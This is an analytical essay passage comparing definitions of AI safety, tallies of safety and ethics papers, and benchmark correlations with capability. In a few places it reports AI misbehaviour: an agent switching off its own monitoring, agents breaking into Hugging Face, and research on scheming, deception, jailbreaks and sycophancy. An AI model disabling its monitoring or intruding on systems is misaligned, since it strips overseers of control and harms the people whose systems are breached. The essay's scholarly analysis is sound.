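### Whether "any harm" marks out a field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a field covering every harm from AI would still leave out some work on AI. It would exclude the work of scholars who ask who has the right to let an algorithm make decisions, or who argue that a person refused a loan deserves an explanation even if it prevents no later harm. It would also exclude seeking justice for people AI has already harmed and using AI to improve life, for instance through new forms of political representation, because these goals are separate from preventing harm. An audit of a hiring model would count as AI safety, but a lawyer's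 work to compensate the applicants the model rejected mostly would not.

A shared aim can hold a field together without shared methods. Public health, for example, includes people who design sewers and people who study why parents refuse vaccines. AI safety probably doesn't work like this yet, since *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) finds that safety and ethics papers mostly study different problems with different methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could reply that they want to end this separation, but then their definition describes a field they hope to create more than one that exists.

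The weakest part of the definition is its reliance on aims. Suppose again that two teams run identical experiments, one to prevent harm and the other out of curiosity. Only the first is doing AI safety, so the definition draws another arbitrary line of the kind Harding and Kirk-Giannini complained about. It also covers any work that a company sincerely describes as harm prevention, perhaps including Anthropic's training of frontier models. If a stated aim is not enough, someone has to judge the company's sincerity or the likely effect of its work, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not say who.

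They also have not shown that every narrower definition explains less, because they test only two. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* restricts the term to harm that nobody intended, without limiting severity or method. This definition covers the power-seeking argument, the software for unusual inputs and an accidentally biased hiring model. It excludes deliberate misuse, but it is a stronger alternative than either definition they reject.

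### Whether priorities would follow merit

Some people who fear extinction worry that a broader field would neglect it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that the Safety Conception would only stop giving research on catastrophe automatic priority. Such research will still come first if it prevents more harm than other research, though they suspect that it does not.

The logic is sound as far as it goes. Let S be the set of all projects that might reduce harm from AI, let C be the smaller set aimed at catastrophe, and let v(p) be the harm that a project p would prevent. Then

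max v(p) over S ≥ max v(p) over C

because every project in C is also in S. People who know v(p) can only gain by considering more projects. Unfortunately, nobody knows it. Suppose a project would cut the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, that is worth 8,000 lives on average, even if future generations count for nothing. If the real figure is one in a billion, the project is worth eight lives. A reviewer comparing it with a hospital project that would save 100 lives needs to know which figure is right, and no experiment will settle it. Two honest reviewers could put the same project at the top and the bottom of the list.

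Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond, in *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, suggest ranking observable harms by combining their severity with the number of people a system reaches. Their proposal draws on a 2023 workshop of safety engineers from other industries, AI researchers and lawyers. If one person feels worse about their body after looking at social media, the harm is small, but it may be very large if a system does this to millions. The method needs some record of how bad a harm is and how often it happens, which exists for car crashes but not for extinction.

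Harding and Kirk-Giannini in effect compare a broad community that ranks projects well with two narrow ones that may not consider some of the best projects. A fairer comparison would assume that all three make mistakes. Restricting a community's scope would then be useful, because it guarantees that somebody works on a problem whose importance nobody can measure. Governments keep separate budgets for cancer and road accidents for similar reasons. Research on bias may need this protection as much as research on extinction does, because it could easily lose out to projects justified by multiplying a tiny probability of catastrophe by the world's population.

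For some purposes, the definition in use matters more than the best definition. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of anti-Black racism and AI safety, adopts the narrow definition in frontier companies' policies because that definition governs which risks make a company act. The study classes most work on bias in language models as ethics, and acknowledges that this makes the statement "race research is classified as ethics" "partly true by construction". A campaigner who wants a company to withdraw a biased model needs to know that the company's safety commitments probably do not cover bias, whatever definition philosophers recommend.

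### Concept creep

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) examine how the meaning of "safety" has changed, but do not recommend a definition. "Concept creep" is the psychologist Nick Haslam's name for the gradual widening of the meanings of words for harm. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant deliberate, repeated aggression among children, aimed at someone with less power. Its meaning then widened *vertically* to include milder acts, including unrepeated and unintended ones, and *horizontally* to include new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague or harassing someone online.

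Fearnley and Habli take their starting point for measuring movement from safety science. In that field, only harm to human health, property or the environment can make a system unsafe. Harm to health means death, broken bones, burns and severe psychological injury such as trauma. They chose this baseline because many authors see AI safety as an extension of safety science, international standards for electronic systems and cars already use it, and engineers broadly agree on what it means.

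Fearnley and Habli find that the term has expanded horizontally from this baseline to cover injustice and extinction. The British AI institute, for example, once listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among "safety-relevant properties". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, classed both discriminatory hiring algorithms and self-driving car crashes as accidental harms. The term has also expanded vertically to cover emotional wellbeing, with researchers proposing to add a mental health benchmark to safety tests for language models. Fearnley and Habli attribute much of this expansion to the technology. A nuclear plant was a largely closed system with well-understood ways of failing, whereas a chatbot can talk to millions of people about almost anything and adapt to each of them.

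Extinction fits this scheme badly. The engineers' list already includes harm to human health, and an event that killed everyone would be the most severe case of it. Fearnley and Habli treat extinction as a new kind of harm partly because existential risk includes the loss of human agency as well as death, which is a fair reason. But the bigger difference seems to be in the evidence, since engineers can estimate the risk of brake failure from past failures and nobody has a comparable record for human extinction.

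What counts as creep also depends on the baseline. Safety science is a natural baseline for the word "safety" but a doubtful one for the phrase "AI safety", which Hibbard was applying to superintelligence by 2003. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* traces the field to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and according to *Studying People to Study AI* it began with alignment and later expanded, in response to critics, to include system safety. In these accounts, the field was concerned with extinction before it took up safety engineering. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a note that they are tracking two changes at once, one over time and one between safety in general and AI safety. "Creep" describes the word "safety" moving from one profession to another better than it describes the history of the phrase "AI safety".

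They see some benefits in the wider meaning. Engineers who look beyond the technical component are more likely to notice how several risks combine. Because readers can no longer assume that "safe" refers to physical injury, a company writing a safety case has to state which harms it considered and for whom it made the risk acceptable.

Broader use of the term has led to vagueness and quarrels. After the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, John Tasioulas, who directs an AI ethics institute at Oxford, complained that the summit's declaration had stretched safety to include human rights, development goals and "pretty much all values under the sun". Other researchers resented sharing a label with effective altruism. Fearnley and Habli conclude that the word would stop being useful if everything became a safety issue, but that a strict return to the old meaning might miss real harms. They ask people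 to say which meaning they intend.

Habli had been less neutral a year earlier in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2024), which defined AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI" and explained the definition almost word by word. The word "use" makes safety depend on the setting, so nobody can judge a diagnostic program apart from the scanner, the doctor and the understaffed hospital around it. "Unacceptable" raises the question of who decides what is acceptable, and Habli wanted the people at risk, or representatives they trust, to take part in that decision. "Freedom" from such risk is hardly ever certain, so engineers express it as a degree of confidence and justify it with a safety case.

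Habli wanted AI safety to be "both expansive and specific" about harm. It would consider bias and misinformation, and use the specialist methods of safety-critical industries to help control physical and psychological injury. One difficulty with this compromise is that engineers ask what level of risk is acceptable, and people may find it much harder to accept a stated rate of discrimination than a stated rate of crashes.

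### Safety and security

Habli separates safety from security by intent, as *AI Safety vs. AI Security* does. That paper illustrates the distinction with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt the message, so Alice attaches a checksum (CRC), a number calculated from the message. Bob recalculates the checksum from the message he receives, and if the two numbers match, the message probably arrived intact. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who changes the message on purpose and calculates a new checksum to go with it. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a message authentication code (MAC), which is calculated from both the message and a secret key, and which Eve cannot reproduce without the key. The two problems call for different tools because Eve can study the defence and adapt to it.

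A self-driving car that brakes perfectly may still be vulnerable to hackers, and a medical system may misdiagnose one group of patients even if it resists hackers. One kind of failure can also cause another, as when someone hijacks the car and crashes it.

Chatbots blur the distinction between AI safety and AI security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* defines security as resilience against attacks on an AI system's data, algorithms or operations. That definition covers someone tricking a chatbot into ignoring its filters and explaining how to poison a person. It fits less well if the chatbot explains this in response to a plain request, because nobody has attacked the system.

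Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, separates safety from security differently. On this account, people judge safety by the risk that society will tolerate, and security by a policy that the system's owner wrote. For example, a gun is secure if it is locked in a safe that only its owner can open, while a society is safe if people do not fire guns at each other. Safety concerns the whole system, including its users, while security often concerns the boundary around one component. Work on safety can stop, at least for a while, when the remaining risk is tolerable, but work on security against an adaptive enemy has to continue. Singhal concludes that frontier safety frameworks, the companies' policies linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards, mostly provide security, because a company sets the limits and then checks whether its model stays inside them.

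The two accounts differ on how to classify an AI agent that switches off its own monitoring without being told to. By the test of intent, this is a safety failure because no human attacker is involved. Singhal would call it a security matter because it breaches the developer's policy. Singhal's version usefully draws attention to who decided that the policy was good enough. But aircraft manufacturers also write specifications and check for departures from them, which is part of how they make aircraft safe. Singhal accepts that such controls can lower real risks, and denies only that they establish that the remaining risk is acceptable.

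### Thresholds, and the safety of a model alone

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", which means keeping the engineers' vocabulary while abandoning the procedure behind it. They begin with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to formalise risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr thought that technical experts should calculate a risk, but that in a democracy others should decide whether to tolerate it. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year among a million people, because people normally accept risks of that size in daily life.

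Engineers turn a tolerable risk into a reliability target for protective systems. The strictest of four standard levels allows a system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and the loosest allows one failure in ten. The safety case comes afterwards and argues that the system meets its target. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's framework reverses this order by using a safety case to set the target. They also object that companies promise, without giving any figure, that a model will not try to undermine their safety measures. They do not think general tests of a model's abilities can make up for the missing figure. Aviation authorities approve a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, and no certificate covers vehicles in general.

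Khlaaf and Myers West's argument is hard to rebut for military systems, their main subject, because an army can specify the mission and the conditions. It is less clear what failure rate anyone could specify for an AI that escapes human control. They regard such fears as speculative, a view that was easier to defend before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which an engineer could now at least include in a list of hazards. The break-in doesn't affect their objection about who sets the threshold, since the companies still largely choose it themselves.

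The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) also insist on context, but they focus mainly on misuse. In *AI safety is not a model property*, they argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. A phishing email might ask someone to click a link before a deadline, as many ordinary office emails do. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model does not see. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email is to make it refuse to write emails, and the only way to guarantee that it never helps a bioterrorist is to make it refuse to help with any bioengineering. They would put most defences where attacks arrive, such as in email scanners, and would test models mainly for early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

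Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used, so models should refuse to produce it. They also say that their argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents. Cullen O'Keefe, replying in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), argued that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful. Because Narayanan and Kapoor had already made exceptions, the two sides disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest.

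AI agents have changed the argument since then. A model that writes one email lacks the context to identify the crime, but an agent that also builds the fake web page and collects the passwords has most of that context and could reasonably refuse. But *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) warns that even a well-aligned model can behave unsafely once developers connect it to tools, memory and long sequences of steps. Safeguards inside the model can therefore do more than Narayanan and Kapoor thought in 2024, although more of the danger comes from outside it.

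### Five projects under five definitions

The definitions differ most visibly when people apply them to particular projects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves discuss bias, bioterrorism and power-seeking, and Fearnley and Habli classify hiring bias, loss of control and psychological harm from chatbots. The other verdicts below follow from the wording of each definition.

| Project | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception | Safety-science baseline | Unintended harm only |
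|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring-bias audit | Yes | No | If it uses hazard and risk analysis | No, because injustice is a later addition | Yes, unless the employer wants the bias |
| Bioweapons-knowledge test | Yes | Yes | Partly: it identifies a hazard but sets no tolerable risk | Deaths count, but engineers treat malice as security | No |
| Essay on power-seeking AI | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed: a later addition, though it concerns deaths | Yes |
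| Self-driving car's braking system | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from hacking |
| Study of dependence on chatbots | Yes | No | Only if it uses hazard and risk analysis | Only for severe psychological injury | Yes, unless the company wants dependence |

Only the Safety Conception covers all five. The Catastrophic Conception excludes the braking system, which most people would probably name first if asked for an example of safety work. It also does not clearly cover the bioweapons test, because this conception concerns future systems and testers can only examine a model that exists.

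The definition limited to unintended harm is the hardest for Harding and Kirk-Giannini to argue against. It covers four of the five projects, including the essay and the braking system, so it explains what those four have in common about as well as "any harm" does. It excludes only the bioweapons test, but such testing is central to the work of frontier companies and government institutes. A defender of the definition could reply that these tests were always security work and were wrongly called safety.

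Defining safety by intent also creates difficulties, however. If a company designs a chatbot to make users dependent because dependence sells subscriptions, the harm is at least partly deliberate. A researcher studying those users would then not be doing safety research, although the same study would count as safety research if the dependence were accidental.

The Engineering Conception concerns methods, while the safety-science baseline concerns kinds of harm, so an audit of a hiring model could satisfy the first and still fall outside the second. Engineers have started to apply their methods to harms outside that baseline. According to *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation, applies one safety framework to both self-driving cars and customer-service chatbots.

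### One name, several names or a different name

Yudkowsky wants separate names for the work of stopping AI from killing everyone and the work of making sure banks' AI gives fair loans. *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (Albergotti, 2024), an article for the news site Semafor, reports his view that these are different projects and that "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently". Yudkowsky also guessed that some people working on bias were widening the term to stop work on extinction. He gave no evidence, and supporters of the broad meaning could as easily accuse him of narrowing the term to exclude them.

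Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, preferred naming the specific worry to using an umbrella term, so that people concerned about deepfakes would talk about deepfakes. This works well in conversation, but a foundation or ministry that wants to address several worries still needs a name for the programme.

Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, asked readers to imagine that the American agency for workplace safety also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. He argued that no single body could do all of this well, and that people should therefore not put every effect of AI under one term. His example is a better argument for separate agencies than for separate terms, since "transport safety" covers both ships and aircraft even though nobody expects one inspector to understand both.

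He also feared that linking bioweapons with arguments about diversity in AI-generated pictures would make both topics politically toxic. Some later events are consistent with that fear. In February 2025, US Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he was "not here to talk about AI safety", and the British institute stopped working on bias that month. But Vance was contrasting safety with economic opportunity, so his remark may have had little to do with the breadth of the term.

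Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that the term had been broad from the start. She said that academics and the companies' trust and safety teams did the founding work, which "always included a broad definition of safety", and that the British government tried in 2023 to narrow the term to technical problems with future systems. She pointed out that Vice President Kamala Harris had used the broad meaning at the time of the Bletchley summit. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) quotes Harris's speech, which called for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to all of humanity to threats to its most vulnerable members.

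Nelson's account is doubtful as a history of the phrase "AI safety". Amodei and colleagues set fairness aside in 2016, and Albergotti writes that until recently people who worked on bias and surveillance thought of themselves as a separate field. The account is much stronger as a history of efforts to make software safe, since John Fox and others were studying dangerous failures in medical AI by 1990.

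In 2023 Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar published an editorial in *Science*, "AI safety on whose terms?" They argued that unchecked digital technology serves power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy, and that making advanced AI safe includes protecting those values. Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* presents the editorial as an argument against a narrow technical approach and for "sociotechnical" research, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it.

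The editorial makes one claim about method and another about scope, and a reader could accept only one of them. Sociotechnical methods have a long history in safety engineering, as Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* points out, but engineers mostly used them to prevent physical harm. An investigator can study how staffing and management contributed to a train crash without believing that democracy is a safety matter.

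The question in the title has more support among engineers. Habli, Khlaaf and Myers West all want people outside the companies to help decide which risks are acceptable, but it is less clear how they would do so. Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, which helped host a workshop on sociotechnical AI safety in November 2023, noted that community advocacy groups were missing from much AI safety work, but that questions remained about exactly what role they should have. Wang asks a related question, "safety for whom?", about Harris's remark that deepfake pictures are "existential" for a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with them. Harris was using the word in a personal sense, so her example is a better argument for caring about other harms than for calling them existential.

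The computer scientist Andrew Ng would drop the phrase "AI safety". In *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”*, Ng (2025) argues that AI resembles a laptop, which is neither safe nor unsafe until somebody uses it. He contrasts this with an aeroplane, which may crash even with a skilled pilot if it is badly built. Ng wants people to stop harmful applications, such as fake pornography, unsafe medical diagnoses and addictive products. He thinks the term "responsible AI" puts the duty on the people who build and use AI applications.

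How well Ng's comparison works depends on the AI system. Someone who uses a chatbot to write a fraudulent letter is misusing it as they might misuse a laptop, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face are more like the badly built aeroplane. Ng is also arguing about policy. He thinks the Bletchley summit slowed down European AI without making anyone safer, and he hoped the Paris summit would speed it up.

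Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Ng that safety depends heavily on use, but they think developers should morally bear some of the cost of harmful uses, since developers profit from the good ones. The rest of society spends money and effort on email filters and other defences against misuse. They say, however, that no legal tool yet exists to make developers pay.

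## Counting papers and checking benchmarks: what is done under the name of safety

Several teams have counted the research published on AI safety, and their totals differ widely because they disagree about which papers qualify. A paper on training a classifier with mislabelled pictures, for example, is safety research in one count and ordinary machine learning in another.

### Peer-reviewed work on today's systems

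In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) tested the common belief that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. On 1 November 2023 they searched two scholarly databases for papers that contained a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for a stage in a system's life, such as "train" or "deploy". The search returned 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential works added 117. They kept 383, all of which gave the need for safe AI as part of their motivation and taught something useful beyond one narrow application.

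Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning bad or unusual data that causes a model to make mistakes. The second largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, including the difficulty of seeing why a neural network gave a particular answer. The smallest group, "undesirable behaviour", contained the few papers that directly discuss existential risk, along with mathematical work on agents that rewrite their own code or resist correction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is largely a continuation of older work on the safety of technology, and that people who do not worry about extinction should feel welcome in the field.

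Much of this result probably comes from the search term "robust". Statisticians use it for methods that tolerate bad data, so a search for it will find many papers on noise and outliers. The search did not require the phrase "AI safety", so the review is good evidence that a lot of research could make AI systems safer, but weaker evidence that the researchers would call their work AI safety. The review also divides papers about the dangers of powerful systems among several groups. Papers on AI systems whose goals differ from human preferences, for example, fall under "lack of control enforcement", which is not one of the small groups.

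Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out most preprints (papers posted online before peer review), much company research, and forums where people discuss existential risk at length. They also searched less than a year after ChatGPT's release, just before the number of safety papers at the main conferences rose steeply.

### Who writes papers with whom

To study collaboration, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They drew up 114 keywords for safety, such as "reward hacking", and 102 for ethics, such as "disparate impact", and kept every paper that matched at least one. In a trial on papers they had labelled by hand, the keywords let through 41% of the papers not about safety and 56% of those not about ethics. They therefore had a language model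 discard papers whose main contribution was in neither field, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. Two human annotators checked a sample of the model's decisions and agreed with more than 90% of them.

Their main measure is homophily, the share of links in a network that join two people of the same kind. Here, two researchers are linked if they have written a paper together. Roytburg and Miller report a homophily of 83.1% for the whole network, which they take to mean that more than four in five collaborations are between authors who focus exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

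That is hard to reconcile with how they labelled the authors. They scored each paper by dividing the number of its safety keywords by the number of its keywords from both lists, then scored each author the same way across all their papers. Authors who scored 1 were labelled "pure safety", those who scored 0 "pure ethics", and those in between "mixed". The network includes only people with at least two papers. Of these 4,564 people, 1,233 were pure safety, 1,003 were pure ethics and 2,328, or 51%, were mixed. Four-fifths of the links can hardly join people in the pure groups if half the people in the network belong to neither.

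Two other published figures suggest what happened. Roytburg and Miller give a homophily of 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. Suppose that the network has only two kinds of author, and take 100 links, of which 16.9 cross between the groups. Let x be the number of safety–safety links and y the number of ethics–ethics links. Then

x / (x + 16.9) = 0.735, so x ≈ 46.9

y / (y + 16.9) = 0.682, so y ≈ 36.2

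and x + y ≈ 83.1, the published total. That would be a remarkable coincidence if mixed authors were in the calculation as a third group. Roytburg and Miller most likely either dropped them or assigned each one to the nearer side, but they do not explain which.

If the 83.1% excludes the mixed authors, it describes fewer than half of the repeat authors and omits the people most likely to work across the divide. If it includes them on one side or the other, it covers all the repeat authors, but many of the "safety" authors have also used the vocabulary of ethics. The division is real in either case, because random links between two groups of this size would stay inside a group only about half the time. But "exclusively" is too strong. Prolific authors can also easily become "mixed", because the safety list includes "testing" and "validation" and the ethics list includes "transparency", so one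 abstract can be enough.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the two fields depends on a handful of people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, so most of this concentration arises because a few scientists publish with very many others. They also measured how many pairs of researchers can reach each other within five steps from co-author to co-author. The share is 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers, 16.9% for pairs with one researcher from each field, and 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

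### The growth of safety papers, 2020 to 2025

*Whose Safety?* (November 2026), by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, counts the safety and ethics papers per year among 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract as safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. A second model then removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a side issue.

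In 2020 they found 34 safety papers among 6,946, and in 2025 they found 1,282 among 20,160:

34 / 6,946 ≈ 0.5%

1,282 / 20,160 ≈ 6.4%

The number of safety papers grew about 38-fold, but the conferences also accepted 2.9 times as many papers overall, so safety's share grew about 13-fold. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, or from 4.6% to 6.0% of the total, so safety's growth did not shrink ethics research overall. At the machine learning and language conferences, however, ethics made up only 4.2% of papers by 2025.

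Safety overtook ethics by 69 papers in 2025, but that lead is small compared with the uncertainty about which papers to count. When Silva and Oduro had a different language model repeat the second stage on a sample, the two models disagreed on whether to keep a paper about 15% of the time. Such errors can't explain the steep rise in safety papers, but they could change which field had more papers in 2025.

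Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) account for 72% of the 2,182 safety papers. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about one of the subjects most closely tied to catastrophe. Fourteen are about scheming and deception by AI systems, 11 about tests for dangerous capabilities, two about controlling systems that may be hostile, and one about biological weapons. Silva and Oduro conclude that the catastrophic risks used to justify the field in public are almost absent from its peer-reviewed papers.

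The number does not measure how much of the work is motivated by fear of a catastrophe. Silva and Oduro counted each paper under one main topic, so research meant to prevent extinction could fall outside the 28. A paper on an attack that tricks a chatbot into giving instructions for a pathogen would probably count as red-teaming. The count also includes 761 papers on interpretability, which Anthropic has described as a way to tell an aligned model from a deceptive one.

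Much of the missing work may also be in the workshops, journals, preprints and industry reports that Silva and Oduro excluded. They cite a large 2024 Google DeepMind study of dangerous capabilities as a preprint, and the safety reports that David Robinson wrote for OpenAI's launches are not conference papers either. Tests for dangerous capabilities often require access to unreleased models, and some of the results are too sensitive to publish in full. Such work would probably be scarce at academic conferences even if companies and government institutes were doing a lot of it.

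Silva and Oduro also found that only 246 safety papers, or 11.3%, mention harm to people, compared with 77.8% of ethics papers. They told the model not to count catastrophic risk on its own, or general references to "harmful content", so an abstract that warned only of human extinction would not have counted. The figure therefore shows that safety abstracts seldom discuss harm to particular people or social groups, but not that safety researchers seldom think about who could get hurt. The data on methods support this narrower reading, since 94% of safety papers rely on automated scores and only about 1% include a study of people.

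### How the definition sets the count

Because Silva and Oduro use the frontier companies' narrow definition of safety, they would count a test of our hiring model as ethics, along with most studies of a chatbot's racial stereotypes. Sorting the papers this way makes it unsurprising that those counted as safety rarely discuss race. Only eight of them mention it, and none names Black communities.

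Silva and Oduro anticipated this objection and added measures that do not depend on the sorting. They identified 254 papers that focus on race and had the model record, separately from each paper's class, whether the abstract described the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety or of ethics. Only three used safety terms. The most telling evidence of how people use the words comes from papers on filters for toxic language and on alignment training. Researchers found that these safeguards themselves harmed some users, especially speakers of African American English, and described this as an ethical problem when they could have called it a failure of a safety measure.

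The two large counts can also be compared paper by paper. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified, and found that the two teams largely agree about ethics. Of the 2,091 papers that Roytburg and Miller put under ethics, Silva and Oduro did the same with 81.1%. For safety the overlap is much smaller. Roytburg and Miller put 1,882 of the matched papers under safety, and Silva and Oduro classified them as follows:

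| Silva and Oduro's class | Share of the 1,882 papers |
|---|---|
| Safety | 27.3% |
| Reliability and explanation | 31.0% |
| General machine learning | 32.1% |
| Ethics | 9.6% |

Roytburg and Miller counted work on robustness, uncertainty and formal verification as safety, as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had encouraged in 2016. Silva and Oduro put such work in a separate category. Over the whole period, Silva and Oduro found almost twice as many ethics papers as safety papers, 4,226 to 2,182, while Roytburg and Miller found nearly equal numbers. The collections of papers differ somewhat, but the difference in definitions probably explains most of the gap. A campaigner could truthfully say that safety research is still smaller than ethics research or that it caught up years ago, depending on which count they cited.

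### What the companies publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares research from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with research from six American universities. The team collected papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, including research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, and used a language model to help pick out those on "safety and reliability". Their definition covers technical and policy research both before and after a product's release. They found 383 such papers from the companies and 795 from the universities.

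The companies increasingly focused their research on alignment and on testing models before release, and gave less attention to bias. Strauss and colleagues report that only academics now do much work on ethics and bias. They also searched titles and abstracts for high-stakes subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright, and found that only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with any of them.

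Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since a company has little reason to publicise the faults of a product it sells. They also blame a lack of access, since companies hold nearly all the records of how people use deployed systems and outsiders cannot study them. The second explanation better fits the universities' figure of only 6%, because universities sell no chatbots. Both explanations can be true, since a company's wish to avoid embarrassment is one reason for keeping the records private.

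The count left out system cards, the documents in which companies describe the tests they ran on a new model. If OpenAI reported a chatbot's bias test only in a system card, the test would not appear in these figures. Strauss and colleagues also did not collect papers from Meta's own website. A company may study whether its product is addictive without publishing the answer, so the number of papers on a subject is a poor guide to how much work a company does on it.

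*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney and Guest, 2024) sorts 80 papers on the technical side of developing AI safely into nine approaches. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published the papers between January 2022 and July 2024. Delaney and Guest then considered which approaches the companies had reason to pursue anyway, and identified three that had few or no papers and that the companies seemed unlikely to take up. They treat a gap as a subject that others may have to fund, whereas Strauss and colleagues treat it as a risk to the public that the seller is neglecting. Delaney and Guest did not look for research on deployed products, so their report cannot show whether the companies neglect it.

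### The idea of safetywashing

Counting papers by subject cannot show whether research labelled "safety" makes anything safer. Some people suspect that part of it does not, and call that part "safetywashing", after "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate their care for the environment. Scholl (2022) proposed the word in *Safetywashing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, though a reader replied that people in AI ethics had been using it in 2018.

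Whether something is safetywashing depends on what the accuser means by safety. *Beware safety washing*, a post on an effective altruism forum, gives as one example a company that says "safety" when it means that its AI is unbiased and not hateful. A commenter objected that anyone who wants AI to be harmless in the future should want it to be harmless now. The commenter added that people can check environmental claims by measuring a company's carbon emissions, whereas nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. On Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, reducing bias is safety work, so the company is not safetywashing.

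Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to replace such accusations with a measurement. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, so the criticism came from inside the field. They studied benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to score models. If every model with better mathematics and general knowledge also scores higher on a "safety" benchmark, a company could train a larger model, do nothing in particular about safety, and advertise the higher score as progress in safety.

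To test for this, they needed a single number for how capable a model is. They took 26 chat models and 12 ordinary tests of ability, including school mathematics, medical questions and common sense, and arranged the scores in a table B, where Bᵢⱼ is the score of model i on test j. They rescaled each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counted for more merely because its scores were more spread out. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weights w₁ to w₁₂ for which the weighted total differs most from model to model. The total is the model's capability score:

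capability score of model i = w₁Bᵢ₁ + w₂Bᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂Bᵢ₁₂

This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models, because a model that does well on one test usually does well on the others. It ranged from −7.56 for a very small model to 4.85 for one of the largest.

Finally, they ranked the models by capability, ranked them again by each safety benchmark, and compared the two orders using Spearman's correlation. It is 100% if the orders are the same, near 0 if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. Different tests of capability correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. A safety benchmark with a figure that high was therefore about as close to capability as one capability test is to another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. Some of their results for chat models were:

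| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral judgements | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists tricks that people use to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
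| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids ruthless behaviour in adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks examined were closely tied to capability. The MT-Bench result is relevant to the old dispute about whether training a chatbot on human preferences counts as safety research. People prefer competent answers, so a benchmark of human preferences mostly measures competence.

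Names and intuitions were poor guides to what a test measured. BBQ, a test of social bias, has two versions. In the first, the text does not contain the answer and the model should decline to guess. In the second, the text does contain the answer, which makes it close to a reading test. The correlation with capability was −37.3% for the first version and 76.8% for the second. The BBQ paper had presented the second version as a point of comparison, and Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for nonetheless reporting it as a measure of safety.

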